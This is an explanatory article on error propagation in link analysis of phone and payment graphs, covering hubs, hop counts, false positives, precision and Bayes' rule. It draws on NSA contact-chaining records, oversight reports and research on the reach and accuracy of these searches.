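# Error propagation in automated link analysis over large communication graphs

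## What is link analysis, and at which steps can it go wrong?

Link analysis is a way of finding people through their recorded contacts. An investigator starts with a suspect, lists the people the suspect has phoned, messaged or paid, and then lists those people's contacts. Intelligence agencies use it to look for unknown members of terrorist groups, and banks and phone companies use much the same methods against fraud. When there are millions of records, software traces the links and often also rates the people it reaches.

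When link analysis works, it works because offenders tend to know one another. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (Akoglu, Tong and Koutra, 2014), a survey of ways to find unusual items in networks, describes two such patterns in fraud: it spreads by word of mouth among acquaintances, or a close group organises it. The survey adds that a fraudster can fake the time or place of a log-in but can hardly see enough of the whole network to blend into it. But offenders also have contacts who are not involved in the crime. A search that follows a smuggler's calls will reach his dentist as well as his supplier. If the first suspicion was wrong, or the phone belonged to somebody else, the search still runs, and the mistake spreads to people who did nothing but answer a call.

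### A graph of ten phones

Suppose police suspect a man of smuggling weapons and want to find the rest of his ring. The table lists his phone, nine others, and the calls among all ten in one month. The data are invented.

| Phone | User | Calls in the month | Hops from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the suspected smuggler | 25 with B, 4 with C, 2 with D | 0 |
| B | his cousin, who passes on messages without knowing what they mean | 25 with A, 12 with E | 1 |
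| C | his dentist | 4 with A, 3 with F | 1 |
| D | a takeaway restaurant | 2 with A, 30 with G, 2 with H, 1 with I, 3 with J | 1 |
| E | his supplier | 12 with B | 2 |
| F | the dentist's sister | 3 with C | 2 |
| G | the takeaway's delivery rider | 30 with D | 2 |
| H, I, J | three customers of the takeaway | 2, 1 and 3 with D | 2 |

These phones and calls make up a communication graph, which is a set of nodes (people, phones or accounts) connected by edges (recorded contacts or payments). This one has ten nodes and nine edges. Phone A is the seed, the number where the search starts because somebody already suspects it. A hop is one step along an edge, so the cousin is one hop from the seed and the supplier is two. A target is someone who really is the kind of person the search is meant to find, and the supplier is the only target among the other nine nodes. The takeaway restaurant is a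 hub, a node with very many contacts. It has only five, but that is a lot in a graph of ten nodes.

Link analysis of phone calls starts with the call detail record (CDR), a phone company's record of which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what was said. Companies create these records to bill customers and detect fraud, according to the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report on the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of American call records (PCLOB, 2014). The records NSA received contained no names or addresses, so a node in a graph built from them is a phone number, and someone has to find out separately who uses it.

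A single edge can represent many records. The *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* for 2018, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives an example with seven phones and six edges. If there are 500 calls along each edge and each call produces a record at both ends, the seven phones produce 6,000 records.

Someone has to choose what counts as an edge. Under the US law that replaced bulk collection in 2015, a call counts. *NSA Privacy Officer Rebecca Richards Explains What Connection Chaining Is* (2016), a post on the blog emptywheel, quotes a congressional report on the law that ruled out entries in a contact list, use of the same wireless router, similar calling patterns and mere physical closeness. Counting any of these looser ties would have added edges between people who may never have spoken.

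Contact chaining means collecting everyone within a set number of hops of a seed. One hop from A brings in the cousin, the dentist and the takeaway, but misses the supplier. Two hops bring in all nine. In a statement attached to PCLOB's 2020 report, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, two members of the oversight board, argued for looking past the first hop because a terrorist leader may speak to the person under investigation only through a trusted intermediary.

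Five of the nine phones in the table are there because of the takeaway: its own phone and those of people who ring it. Real hubs, such as voicemail numbers, have far more contacts. Analysts can remove hubs before they search, and PCLOB noted that NSA's technical staff could remove "high volume" numbers. Without the takeaway, the two-hop search returns four phones, including the supplier's. But if the supplier had worked at the takeaway and used its phone, removing that phone would have caused the search to miss him.

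A payment graph has the same form, with accounts in place of phones and transfers in place of calls. Here A is an account that a bank suspects of receiving stolen money, B is the cousin's account through which the money passes, and D is the account of a shop that strangers pay all day.

### Right and wrong flags

Once the search reaches a phone, it needs a rule for deciding whether to treat the phone's user as a suspect. Akoglu and colleagues described the usual rule, in which software scores each node and flags those that score above a threshold, which a person sets or the software estimates. For example, the police might flag every phone that exchanged more than ten calls with a phone nearer the seed. This rule would flag the cousin (25 calls), the supplier (12) and the delivery rider (30).

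| | Target | Not a target |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 true positive (E) | 2 false positives (B, G) |
| Not flagged | 0 false negatives | 6 true negatives (C, D, F, H, I, J) |

A false positive is a flag on someone who is not a target, and a false negative is a target whom the rule failed to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the rule wrongly flags, here 2 out of 8, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are targets, here 1 out of 3. The two figures are easy to confuse, but although the rule flagged a quarter of the non-targets, two-thirds of the people it flagged were non-targets. Bayes' rule relates the two figures through the base rate, which is the share of a group who are targets before any test.

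A stricter threshold does not always help. If the police raise it to more than twenty calls, the rule still flags the cousin and the rider but misses the supplier, who makes few calls. The false-positive rate stays at 25% and precision falls to zero. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, which Akoglu and colleagues warned can be hard to estimate beforehand. A company may lose an honest customer by treating them as a fraudster, while a patient may die if a doctor misses their cancer.

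Often nobody can fill in the columns of the table. Akoglu and colleagues pointed out that data of this kind mostly come without a reliable list of who is a target, and that people who try to draw one up are inconsistent. They cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that experienced radiologists contradicted themselves 20% of the time when they saw the same chest X-ray twice. False negatives are probably the hardest to count, because investigators have little reason to look into phones that the rule didn't flag.

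### Eight steps from record to action

Between a phone call and a knock on the door lie eight steps, and an error can enter at any of them.

1. Record: a phone company logs a call. The log may hold a wrong number or a wrong time.
2. Identity: someone works out who uses the number, and entity resolution settles which records belong to the same person or account. The number may have passed to a new customer in the meantime.
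3. Edge: software joins two numbers that appear in the same record. A misdialled call then links two strangers.
4. Seed: an official approves a number as a starting point. The report behind the suspicion may be mistaken.
5. Expansion: software collects everyone within the set number of hops. A hub that nobody removed brings in all its customers.
6. Score: a fixed rule or a machine-learned model rates each node. A guilt-by-association score, which depends wholly or partly on a node's neighbours, can rise merely because a neighbour's score is wrong.
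7. Human review: an analyst confirms or dismisses the flag. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn this into a formality.
8. Action: police search a home, or a bank freezes an account. They may be acting on a flag that a colleague has already withdrawn.

Not every system has all eight steps. According to PCLOB, NSA stated that it ran no pattern-based searches of its bulk call records and that every search began with a specific number, so a score was not necessarily used at that point.

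The order matters because each step builds on the output of the one before. Suppose an analyst believes the flag on the delivery rider and makes the rider a second seed. The takeaway's three customers are now two hops from two suspects instead of one. They look more suspicious, although nobody has learnt anything new about them. A false-positive cascade is a set of wrong flags that arise because someone treated an earlier wrong flag as true.

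Documented errors cluster at the early steps, partly because those are the steps that overseers audit. In its *Annual Report 2024*, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees surveillance powers in the UK, counted 1,730 errors in which police forces, phone companies and others wrongly obtained or disclosed communications data, equal to 0.50% of authorisations. Law enforcement agencies accounted for 1,361 of the errors and telecommunications operators for 360, and most resulted from human error. MI5, the domestic security service, separately reported 113 errors with bulk personal datasets, up from 43 the year before. Most were typing mistakes in a person of interest's details, phone number or other identifier.

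These counts depend on how closely someone checks for errors. The rise at MI5 followed stricter auditing, and the authorities themselves report most of the errors that IPCO learns about. In 2024, IPCO found no errors that met the legal test for "serious", which requires significant harm or prejudice to the person concerned.

A small error can affect the last step of an investigation, even one that involves no graph or hops. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes a case in which investigators had the internet address from which someone had uploaded indecent images of children, and needed the name of the customer who held that address at the time. The member of staff who requested the data selected 2019 instead of 2018, so the request returned a different customer's details. The police obtained a warrant and arrested an innocent person before anyone caught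 the error.

Checks on the records may not catch such errors. According to NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016), the agency plays no role in ensuring that phone companies' records match the calls that took place. It inspects the records to confirm that they fall within the court's order, not that they are accurate. The companies have their own reasons to keep accurate records, including billing, but false edges have still got through. According to Electrospaces, a weblog on signals intelligence, NSA's general counsel said in 2018 that one or more companies had sent numbers that the targets had never contacted, and that NSA had then used those numbers to request second-hop records.

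The seed is itself a conclusion, so it should be doubted as much as any record. To use a number as a seed in its bulk programme, NSA needed a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with terrorism. PCLOB illustrated the standard with two intelligence reports, one of a person emailing a known suspect to further terrorist activity and the other of a phone number that person was believed to use. If the second report is wrong, the search starts from a stranger's phone. Approval lasted a year, or six months if an American was thought to use the number, and the number could change hands in that time.

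### Collection, flag and action

In the ten-phone example, the two-hop search collects everybody's records and the rule flags three people. Suppose an analyst recognises the rider's calls as work, dismisses that flag and passes the other two to the police, who search the homes of the supplier and the cousin. The takeaway's customers have lost some privacy, but nobody suspects them of anything. The rider was under suspicion for an afternoon and will never hear of it. The cousin, who is also innocent, has had his home searched. Calling all eight innocent people false positives would overstate the error, but counting only the cousin would leave out the intrusion on the other seven.

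Arguments about surveillance often confuse these. The number of phones in a database measures collection, and PCLOB reported that no person ever saw the vast majority of the records NSA collected. But collection alone has consequences. Under the automated search process that a court approved in 2012, records within three hops of any approved seed went into a separate repository, the "corporate store". Analysts could search it using numbers that nobody suspected, and the usual five-year limit on keeping records did not apply. The records of a customer of the takeaway could end up there just because the customer was within three hops of a seed, even if the customer was never flagged.

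The European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), divided the bulk interception of communications into similar stages. UK Human Rights Blog's *UK’s Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021) lists the four stages: interception and initial storage, the application of selectors such as an email address, examination by analysts, and use of the "final product", which includes sharing it. The court held that the interference with privacy increases from stage to stage, and it required safeguards at every stage from the first onward.

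Outsiders can see some of these stages much better than others. The court accepted that states have a legitimate need for secrecy, and that little, if any, information about how such a scheme operates will therefore be public. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence had to declassify even the yearly surveillance statistics before their release (ODNI, 2025). Those statistics include orders, targets, search terms and records received, but not how many people analysts flagged through contact chaining or how many of the flags were wrong. Outsiders would need both numbers to calculate the precision of an intelligence search.

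## How many people does a chain of two or three hops reach?

As a quick estimate, a search of h hops reaches about d^h phones at the last hop if every phone has d contacts. With 40 contacts each, one hop reaches 40 phones, two hops reach 1,600 and three hops reach 64,000. Including the seed and the earlier hops raises the three-hop total only slightly, to 65,641.

Published estimates for the same number of hops can still differ widely, because a search can "reach" a phone either by collecting all of its records or merely by finding it in the records of somebody who called it. *How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records* (2016), an article on the Electrospaces weblog, quotes an example from PCLOB's 2014 report in which each phone has 75 new contacts. A three-hop query then collects the complete records of 5,625 phones at the second hop, and those records include more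 than 420,000 phones at the third. In *MetaPhone*, a blog post of December 2013, Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler interpreted the court's rules as covering the complete records of third-hop phones too, so that phones one hop further out would also appear. This seemed to them to be the basis of a widely cited figure of 2.5 million phones from a seed with 40 contacts (40⁴ is 2.56 million).

Multiplying also counts every contact as new, but a person's contacts often phone one another. Suppose the seed has 40 contacts and each of them has 39 others. If 10 of those 39 are already contacts of the seed, 29 are left. If each remaining phone is linked to two of the seed's contacts, the second hop adds 40 × 29 ÷ 2 = 580 phones, little more than a third of the simple estimate.

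Hubs, by contrast, raise the count. The ten phones in the smuggling example have 1.8 contacts on average, which gives an estimate of 1.8², or about three phones, at the second hop. The search from the smuggler's phone finds six, four of them through the takeaway.

### Why a contact has more contacts than average

A search reaches phones by following edges rather than by picking phones at random, so it is more likely to reach a phone with many edges. In the example, five of the nine edges connect to the takeaway and only one connects to the rider's phone. Someone who follows a random edge to a random end is therefore five times as likely to arrive at the takeaway as at the rider's phone.

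Let k be the number of contacts a phone has, which network researchers call its degree. Write ⟨k⟩ for the average of k over all phones and ⟨k²⟩ for the average of its square. The chance of arriving at a phone along a random edge is proportional to k, so the phones at the ends of edges have ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ contacts on average. One of those contacts is the phone the search has just come from. Subtracting it gives the mean excess degree, the average number of further contacts that each arrival opens up:

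mean excess degree = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1

For the ten phones, the contact counts add up to 18 and their squares to 48, so the mean excess degree is 48/18 − 1, or about 1.67. Subtracting one from the plain average would give 0.8.

Since ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² plus the variance of k, the average number of contacts for a phone at the end of an edge is ⟨k⟩ plus the variance divided by ⟨k⟩. The second term is zero only when every phone has the same number of contacts, and it grows as the numbers become more unequal. A few enormous hubs can make it far larger than ⟨k⟩.

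In a hypothetical country with many millions of phones, 999 in every 1,000 have 40 contacts and the other one is a hub with 10,000. The mean excess degree is about 2,030, so if links form at random, a search from an ordinary phone with 40 contacts will find about 81,000 phones at the second hop. Squaring the average number of contacts, which is about 50, would give only 2,500. Roughly eight of the 40 contacts are hubs, and nearly all of the 81,000 phones are reached through them. The true number would be somewhat lower, because hubs share contacts and the formula counts each shared contact more than once.

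### Measurements on real phones

Stanford researchers Mayer and Mutchler tested the simple estimate on call and text records from volunteers who had installed their Android app. Over 90% of the participants belonged to a single connected piece of the graph. The researchers had expected many disconnected pieces, because only one pair among the hundreds of participants had ever called each other. Within the connected piece, a participant was on average two hops from more than 10% of participants and within four hops of more than 65%.

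The most common outside number was T-Mobile's voicemail system, which alone linked 17.5% of the participants. Any two of them were two hops apart because they used the same phone company, which had over 45 million subscribers in the United States. But a number that 17.5% of people call links only about 3% of all possible pairs (0.175 squared), so voicemail explains only part of the two-hop result. Other hubs must account for the rest, and the researchers found several: the shared numbers from which Skype placed calls, a Google number for confirming accounts, and telephone spammers, who try to call as many people as they can.

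The researchers had to simulate three hops because they had no records from the phones of people outside the study. In each of 10,000 runs, they picked a random participant as the seed and followed paths through the hubs. They consistently reached a majority of participants' numbers. They acknowledged that their volunteers were not representative of American phone users and that nobody outside NSA knew what its seeds were like, so they could not put confidence bounds on the results.

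Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell published a fuller version in a scientific journal in 2016. The data covered 823 adult volunteers over eight months, according to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*. According to the paper's two main estimates of reach, quoted by Inverse, NSA analysts had legal authority until 2013 to access the phone records of most of the US population, and under the later, stricter rules one seed would on average give them access to the records of about 25,000 subscribers. The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" in a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2016). They added that the hard part of a larger study would be getting the data, not doing the computing.

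These are estimates of what the rules allowed, and NSA seems to have used less. According to *How NSA contact chaining combines domestic and foreign phone records*, NSA's counterterrorism branch had a policy of stopping at two hops, and an analyst needed a manager's approval for a third. The article also disputes PCLOB's account that automated three-hop searches filled the "corporate store", and states that NSA never got those searches working. The number of seeds also fell. Mayer and Mutchler wrote in 2013 of "tens of thousands" of qualified seeds, which fits the roughly 27,000 approved numbers that an internal NSA review (2009) found on file in January 2009. By 2012 there were fewer than 300, and in 2013 there were 423.

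The best measurement of reach comes from a much larger set of records, the call and text logs of 1.4 million customers of one mobile phone provider over four weeks. In *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023) drew an edge between any two customers who had called or texted each other at least once, chose seeds at random, and calculated the share of all edges an agency would see. Under their two-hop rule, the agency sees every edge that touches a seed or a seed's direct contact. Under the three-hop rule, it also sees the edges of the contacts' contacts.

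With 140 phones (0.01% of the total) as seeds, the two-hop rule exposed 18.6% of all communications on the network and the three-hop rule exposed 86.6%. One hop exposes only 0.02%, whatever the shape of the graph, because each edge connects two phones and either may be a seed. The second hop therefore multiplied the share by about 900.

A rough calculation shows that hubs must be responsible for this reach. If one phone in 10,000 is a seed, then for 18.6% of edges to have a seed at or next to one of their ends, the two phones on an edge must have an average of at least about 2,000 contacts between them. Few people ring a thousand numbers in a month, so phones with far more contacts must raise the average. Houssiau and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing the phone network with artificial ones. It behaved much like a Barabási–Albert graph, a standard model with built-in hubs.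 Seeds exposed less of the network in a model where contacts form tight local groups, because people in such groups share contacts.

The dataset leaves out calls to customers of other companies. It also counts a pair who texted once the same as a pair who talk every day, so the 18.6% is a share of relationships, not of calls. Choosing seeds at random is a bigger problem, because suspects are not a random sample. A cautious smuggler may ring three people, while a fraudster who works from a call centre may ring thousands. The number of seeds is realistic, however. Houssiau and colleagues cite a French agency that had more than 10,000 phone numbers under surveillance at any one time.

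The number of people reached depends on the period the records cover as well as the number of hops. Houssiau and colleagues found that the share of edges observed rose sharply as the observation period grew. In an interview with Stanford News (2016), Mutchler suggested that shortening the time window in the US rules would reduce the number of people caught in a search.

All of these figures measure collection. Neither research team modelled which of the phones would come under suspicion.

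### The official counts

From the end of 2015, NSA had to obtain call records from phone companies under individual court orders, with a limit of two hops. ODNI published these counts:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| Estimated targets of the orders | 42 | 40 | 11 |
| Call detail records received | 151,230,968 | 534,396,285 | 434,238,543 |

(A "target" here is a person named in an order, who may or may not turn out to be a terrorist.)

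Dividing 434 million records by 14 orders gives a poor estimate of the number of records each order produced. The records include duplicates, because one call can produce a record at each end and two companies can report the same call. They also include records that arrived in 2018 under orders from 2017, which helps explain why the number of orders fell by about two-thirds while the number of records fell by less than a fifth.

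The count of phone numbers is more useful. From 23 May to 31 December 2018, the records contained 19,372,544 different phone numbers, including foreign ones. There is no figure for the earlier months because NSA had only just developed a way to count distinct numbers. It had also begun deleting its older records after discovering that it had received some without authorisation.

The orders in force during those months can have covered at most 51 targets, 40 from 2017 and 11 from 2018. Dividing the total by 51 gives an average of at least 380,000 phone numbers per target, and the average would be higher if some numbers were reached from more than one target. Targets who used several phones, each of them a seed, may explain part of this, but at 40 contacts per phone, a target would need more than 230 phones, with no contacts in common, to reach 380,000 numbers in two hops. Either the targets'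 phones had far more than 40 contacts each, or the second hop went through hubs.

PCLOB pointed out that this was not bulk collection, despite the large volume. The government later suspended the programme and deleted the records. The 19 million figure, like the researchers' figures, measures the extent of collection.

### Removing hubs

If hubs cause most of the growth, the obvious remedy is to remove them from the graph before the search. An analyst or a program lists the numbers that belong to no particular person, or that have more than a set number of contacts, and deletes them. In the imaginary country above, this leaves an ordinary phone with about 32 contacts, each of which has 31 others. Two hops then reach about 1,000 phones instead of 81,000.

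Removing hubs also keeps analysts from mistaking a shared service number for a shared acquaintance. Analysts can compare two suspects' contact chains and look for numbers that appear in both, since a person both suspects know may be worth investigating. A voicemail number will always appear in both. NSA's staff passed lists of such numbers to colleagues partly, according to NSA's review, to reduce the risk of wrongly associating phone numbers with targets.

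Excluding hubs can remove real intermediaries, as when a supplier uses the takeaway's phone. emptywheel's *Three-Hopping the Corporate Store, in Theory* (2013), a reply to the Stanford blog post, argues that choosing which busy numbers to exclude is sometimes a matter of judgment, and that the most valuable intelligence could disappear if targets use those numbers, knowingly or not. The risk is small for a national voicemail system but much larger for a takeaway or a shop, and shops are also hubs in payment graphs.

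A milder rule keeps the hub in the results but does not follow its other edges. The takeaway restaurant would stay on the list of the smuggler's contacts, and an analyst could ask who works there, but the search would not add the rider and the three customers. The search would still miss anyone whose only connection to the seed runs through the hub.

Houssiau and colleagues tested another option, a cap on the number of contacts a node may have, using data on Facebook friendships. They assumed 270,000 seed accounts and a one-hop search. A cap of 1,000 friends lowered the share of profiles observed only from 32.9% to 32.6%. A cap of 250, which affected almost half of all users, lowered it to 24.3%. This is weak evidence about phone searches, because Facebook already limited users to 5,000 friends, so the graph had no hub comparable to a voicemail number. The test also did not cover the second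 hop, where hubs expand a search most.

NSA did remove some hubs. The work of about 25 "data integrity analysts" included searching the domestic call records for numbers that should not be part of any analysis. In January 2004, NSA engineers had built a "defeat list" for numbers that had little analytic value and slowed the system down. Putting a number on the list removed every reference to it from the contact chaining databases. NSA's review found that only eight numbers from the domestic records had ever gone onto this list. Analysts may have removed more than eight hubs from domestic searches, because the list also held numbers from foreign collection, and NSA had kept a separate list for the domestic records since November 2008. The declassified review does not give the length of either list.

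To find hubs, NSA's analysts had to examine call records without starting from an approved seed. They then shared the hubs' numbers with colleagues who had no permission to use the domestic records. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), filed with the surveillance court, listed this sharing among NSA's breaches of the court's orders and noted that the court had since authorised it. Mayer and Mutchler found nothing in the court's opinions that required NSA to remove hubs. To them, the court seemed to regard the work as an additional intrusion because it meant analysing the whole database.

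emptywheel concluded that if the data integrity analysts did what NSA's documents describe, the Stanford findings should be moot. That is fair for the voicemail number, which anyone would recognise, but less so for the thousands of smaller hubs that nobody has listed. The blog also noted that these analysts worked with much less oversight than others, and that NSA had a reason to leave hubs in, because a wider search put more records where analysts could use them freely.

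Some busy numbers probably remained under the later system. ODNI stated that the 19 million phone numbers for 2018 included some that businesses used for marketing, and a marketing line may call thousands of people a day. NSA had to send each first-hop number back to the phone companies to obtain the second hop, so it could have withheld these numbers, but ODNI did not report whether it did.

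## What is the chance that a flagged contact is a real target?

A test that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand can still be wrong about almost everyone it flags if the police run it on a whole country, because nearly everyone tested is innocent.

Suppose a country has 50 million people, 500 of whom smuggle weapons. The police have a program that scores phone records. It flags 90% of smugglers and 0.1% of everyone else. The table shows the results of running the program on three groups. The figures are invented, and the fractions are averages over many searches.

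| Group | People | Smugglers | Smugglers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 50,000,000 | 500 | 450 | 50,000 | 0.9% |
| Everyone within two hops of a real smuggler | 1,600 | 8 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 82% |
| Everyone within two hops of an innocent person | 1,600 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.6 | 0.9% |

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any group. If b is the base rate, s the share of targets that the test flags, and f the false-positive rate, then

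precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of the group who are flagged targets, and the denominator is the share who are flagged.

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × s/f

A target is s/f times as likely to be flagged as anyone else. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and here it is 0.9/0.001, or 900. The whole country has one smuggler for every 99,999 other people, so the odds that a person is a smuggler are 1 to 99,999 before a flag and 900 to 99,999, or about 1 to 111, after it. A detective who hears the figure of 900 may think the odds of guilt are 900 to 1. The detective would be leaving out the odds before the flag, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

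### The same test near a suspect

In the second row, the police start from a smuggler they have already identified and test only the 1,600 people within two hops. Smugglers deal with one another, so this group contains eight of them. The odds before the test are 1 to 199, and a flag raises them to 900 to 199, or about 4.5 to 1. Precision is higher than before because the police are testing a group with 500 times the base rate, not because the test is better.

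The 82% precision depends heavily on the share of smugglers in the group. With one smuggler among the 1,600 instead of eight, precision would be 36%. If hubs expanded the search to 81,000 people without adding smugglers, the test would wrongly flag 81 people and precision would be 8%. Removing hubs can therefore improve precision as well as protect privacy.

In the third row, the seed is an innocent person whom the police chose by mistake. This person's contacts are no more likely to be smugglers than anyone else, so precision falls back to 0.9%. The test wrongly flags 1.6 people per search whether or not the seed is a smuggler, but around an innocent seed there are almost no correct flags. An analyst cannot tell from a single flag which kind of search produced it. The total number of flags is a hint, since a real smuggler's contacts produce about nine and an innocent person's produce one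 or two.

Over many searches, precision depends on how often the seeds are right. If half the seeds are wrong, 69% of flagged people will be smugglers, and if nine in ten are wrong, 31% will be.

### The case against data mining

Between 2003 and 2008, Americans argued over whether their government could find terrorists by data mining (searching large databases for revealing patterns). Critics relied mainly on the arithmetic in the first row of the table.

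Bruce Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) includes calculations by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university. Rudmin assumed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans. If the NSA monitored everyone's calls and emails, caught 40% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everybody else, only 1.3% of the people it flagged would be terrorists. Catching 70% would raise this to 2.3%. Even if the NSA caught 90% and wrongly flagged only 0.001% of everybody else, the figure would be 23%. Rudmin called such a system useless because its flags would be right less than half the time.

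In the comments under the post, one reader objected that a precision of 1% would leave NSA with only about 100 people to check for each terrorist. Another noted that a group chosen by coin toss would have the same tiny share of terrorists as the population. Their objections are reasonable, because a precision of 1.3% is about 4,000 times the base rate. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged, since an analyst can look through 76 people's phone records to find one terrorist, but the police can hardly search 76 homes.

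Rudmin's calculations covered only monitoring the whole population. The same tests would be much more precise in a search that starts from a real suspect. Among the 1,600 people around the smuggler, even the weakest of Rudmin's three tests would have a precision of about 95%.

Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, named three conditions for data mining to work: the crime must be reasonably common, it must have a well-defined profile, and false alarms must do little harm. Credit card fraud meets all three. Thieves misuse about 1% of American cards each year and follow familiar patterns, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder. Terrorism meets none of the conditions. With one real plot among a billion possible ones each year, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 10 million false alarms, or about 27,000 a day. (The article gives 270,000 a day, which is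 ten times too high.) Schneier wanted investigators to decide whom to investigate and then direct the computers accordingly, which is closer to following links than to scanning a population.

Jeff Jonas, then an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, drew this distinction explicitly in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They opposed only "pattern-based" analysis, which looks for statistical signs of terrorism in large data sets. They objected to its false positives, and also argued that terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another for a program to learn what planning one looks like.

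Their main example was a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, drew up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Asher searched for people whose characteristics might suggest ties to terrorism and ended with the 1,200 he considered most dangerous, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper called this a false positive rate of over 99%, but in the terms used here, the list had a precision of 0.4% and a false positive rate of only about 0.0004% among innocent Americans. They pointed out that Asher made the list when the attackers and their methods were already known, so a search before the attacks would probably have done worse.

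Jonas and Harper recommended "subject-based" analysis, which traces links from known people. American agencies already suspected two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, before the attack. The hijackers had shared homes, addresses, a phone number and a frequent-flyer number, and Jonas and Harper argued that investigators could have followed these connections from one plotter to the next. This is good evidence that the links existed but weaker evidence about precision, because Jonas and Harper picked out the useful links afterwards and did not count the landlords, flatmates and neighbours whom the same search would have reached.

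The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), written by a committee of scientists, lawyers and former officials, made a similar distinction. The committee considered it neither feasible nor desirable to identify terrorists automatically from anomalies. Ordinary people often do unusual things, and the more characteristics a program considers together, the more people look unusual in some way. The committee expected minimal benefits when a program had no known suspect or past examples to learn from. It was more hopeful about searching for patterns that analysts already had reason to link to terrorism, provided that nobody acted on the result alone.

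The National Research Council judged subject-based techniques, which start from a specific person or event, "certain to be very useful" for finding others. It based this judgment on ordinary police practice, in which an investigator looks at the contacts and finances of somebody already "under strong suspicion". The committee gave no figure for their precision. It also reported little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the existing programmes for detecting terrorists by automated analysis.

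The critics of population-wide searches mostly favoured following links from a suspect, and the second row of the table supports them if the suspect is the right one. If the suspect is the wrong person, a flagged contact is no more likely to be a real target than someone flagged by scanning the whole country, and the critics' arithmetic then counts against link analysis too.

### A simulation of linked suspects

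Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, three computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, had already answered an early version of the argument about false positives in *Information Awareness* (2003). They were responding to critics of Total Information Awareness, a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA also helped to fund their work, though they wrote that they were neither defending nor attacking any particular system.

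They argued that the critics had imagined an unrealistically simple search that tested each person separately, gave only a yes or a no, and ran once. A real system could use the links between people, rank people by score instead of dividing them into two groups, and use the results of one pass to improve the next.

A simulation tested this with 1,000 groups of five people. Each group had a 2% chance of consisting entirely of targets, which gives about 100 targets among 5,000 people. Everyone had four outgoing links, and each link had a 50% chance of leading to another member of the same group. The first pass gave each person a random score from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for ordinary people and 1.5 for targets. As a result, many ordinary people outscored many targets.

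The second pass replaced each person's score with the average of that score and the scores of everyone linked to them. An innocent person whose score was high by chance usually had low-scoring neighbours, which pulled the average down, while a target with a low score usually had some high-scoring neighbours, which pulled it up. For any given share of targets caught, the second pass produced fewer false positives than the first. The advantage grew when more links stayed within groups.

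Jensen and colleagues measured success mainly by the chance that a random target outranks a random non-target. This measure doesn't depend on the base rate, so they can't use it to answer the critics' main objection. However, the simulation's settings are enough to calculate precision, the share of flagged people who are real targets. At a threshold that catches half of the targets, the first pass wrongly flags 6.7% of non-targets, so its precision is 13%. A rough calculation suggests that the second pass wrongly flags about 3% of non-targets and has a precision of about 25%.

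That is a large improvement, but the simulation's base rate of 2% was unrealistically high. According to the paper, even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than one in 10,000 Americans. At one in 10,000, the same second pass would have a precision of only about 0.2%. The simulation is good evidence that links can improve a score. It does not show that such a score would be accurate enough to search a population, and the researchers said this was not its purpose.

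They also tried collecting less data. The program picked the 2% of people with the highest initial scores, then gathered the links of those people and of their contacts. It ranked people less accurately than before, but needed complete records for only about 10% of them. This is contact chaining in which the program chooses the seeds, and with the settings above, about three-quarters of those seeds would have been innocent people.

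The method depends on targets knowing other targets, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that it would offer almost no advantage against terrorists who act alone. Terrorists could also avoid contacting one another, or make extra calls to strangers to hide their group. The simulation also assumed that the first pass's mistakes were unrelated to who was linked to whom, which the researchers thought "almost certainly false" in many real cases. Members of a family or a workplace have a lot in common, so a test that is wrong about one may be wrong about all of them, and averaging their scores would then confirm the mistake.

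### Several stages of testing

Jensen's work came up again in the later dispute. Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy research centre, told a US Senate committee that Jonas and Harper had a naive view of how detection systems work (*The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, 2007). Taipale accepted that a single test for something very rare produces mostly false positives, but argued that real systems work in stages. They start with a group at higher risk, apply a broad test, and then apply a more accurate and costly one only to those who remain. If the later tests confirm a target, investigators can follow that person's links to find others whom the first test missed.

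In the smuggling case, suppose the police give a second, equally accurate test to everyone the first one flags. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, the second flags only 50 of the 50,000 innocent people and 405 of the 450 smugglers, so precision rises from 0.9% to 89%.

If a tenth of those innocent people have a trait that triggers both tests, such as a job that involves late calls to ports, the second test flags all 5,000 of them again, along with 45 of the rest. Precision is then only 7%. The gain from staged testing in practice therefore depends on how often the tests are wrong about the same people. Taipale cited research models in which staged testing greatly reduced false positives with virtually no missed targets, but said that real systems needed more study to see whether the drawbacks would be acceptable.

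### Why several links may be one piece of evidence

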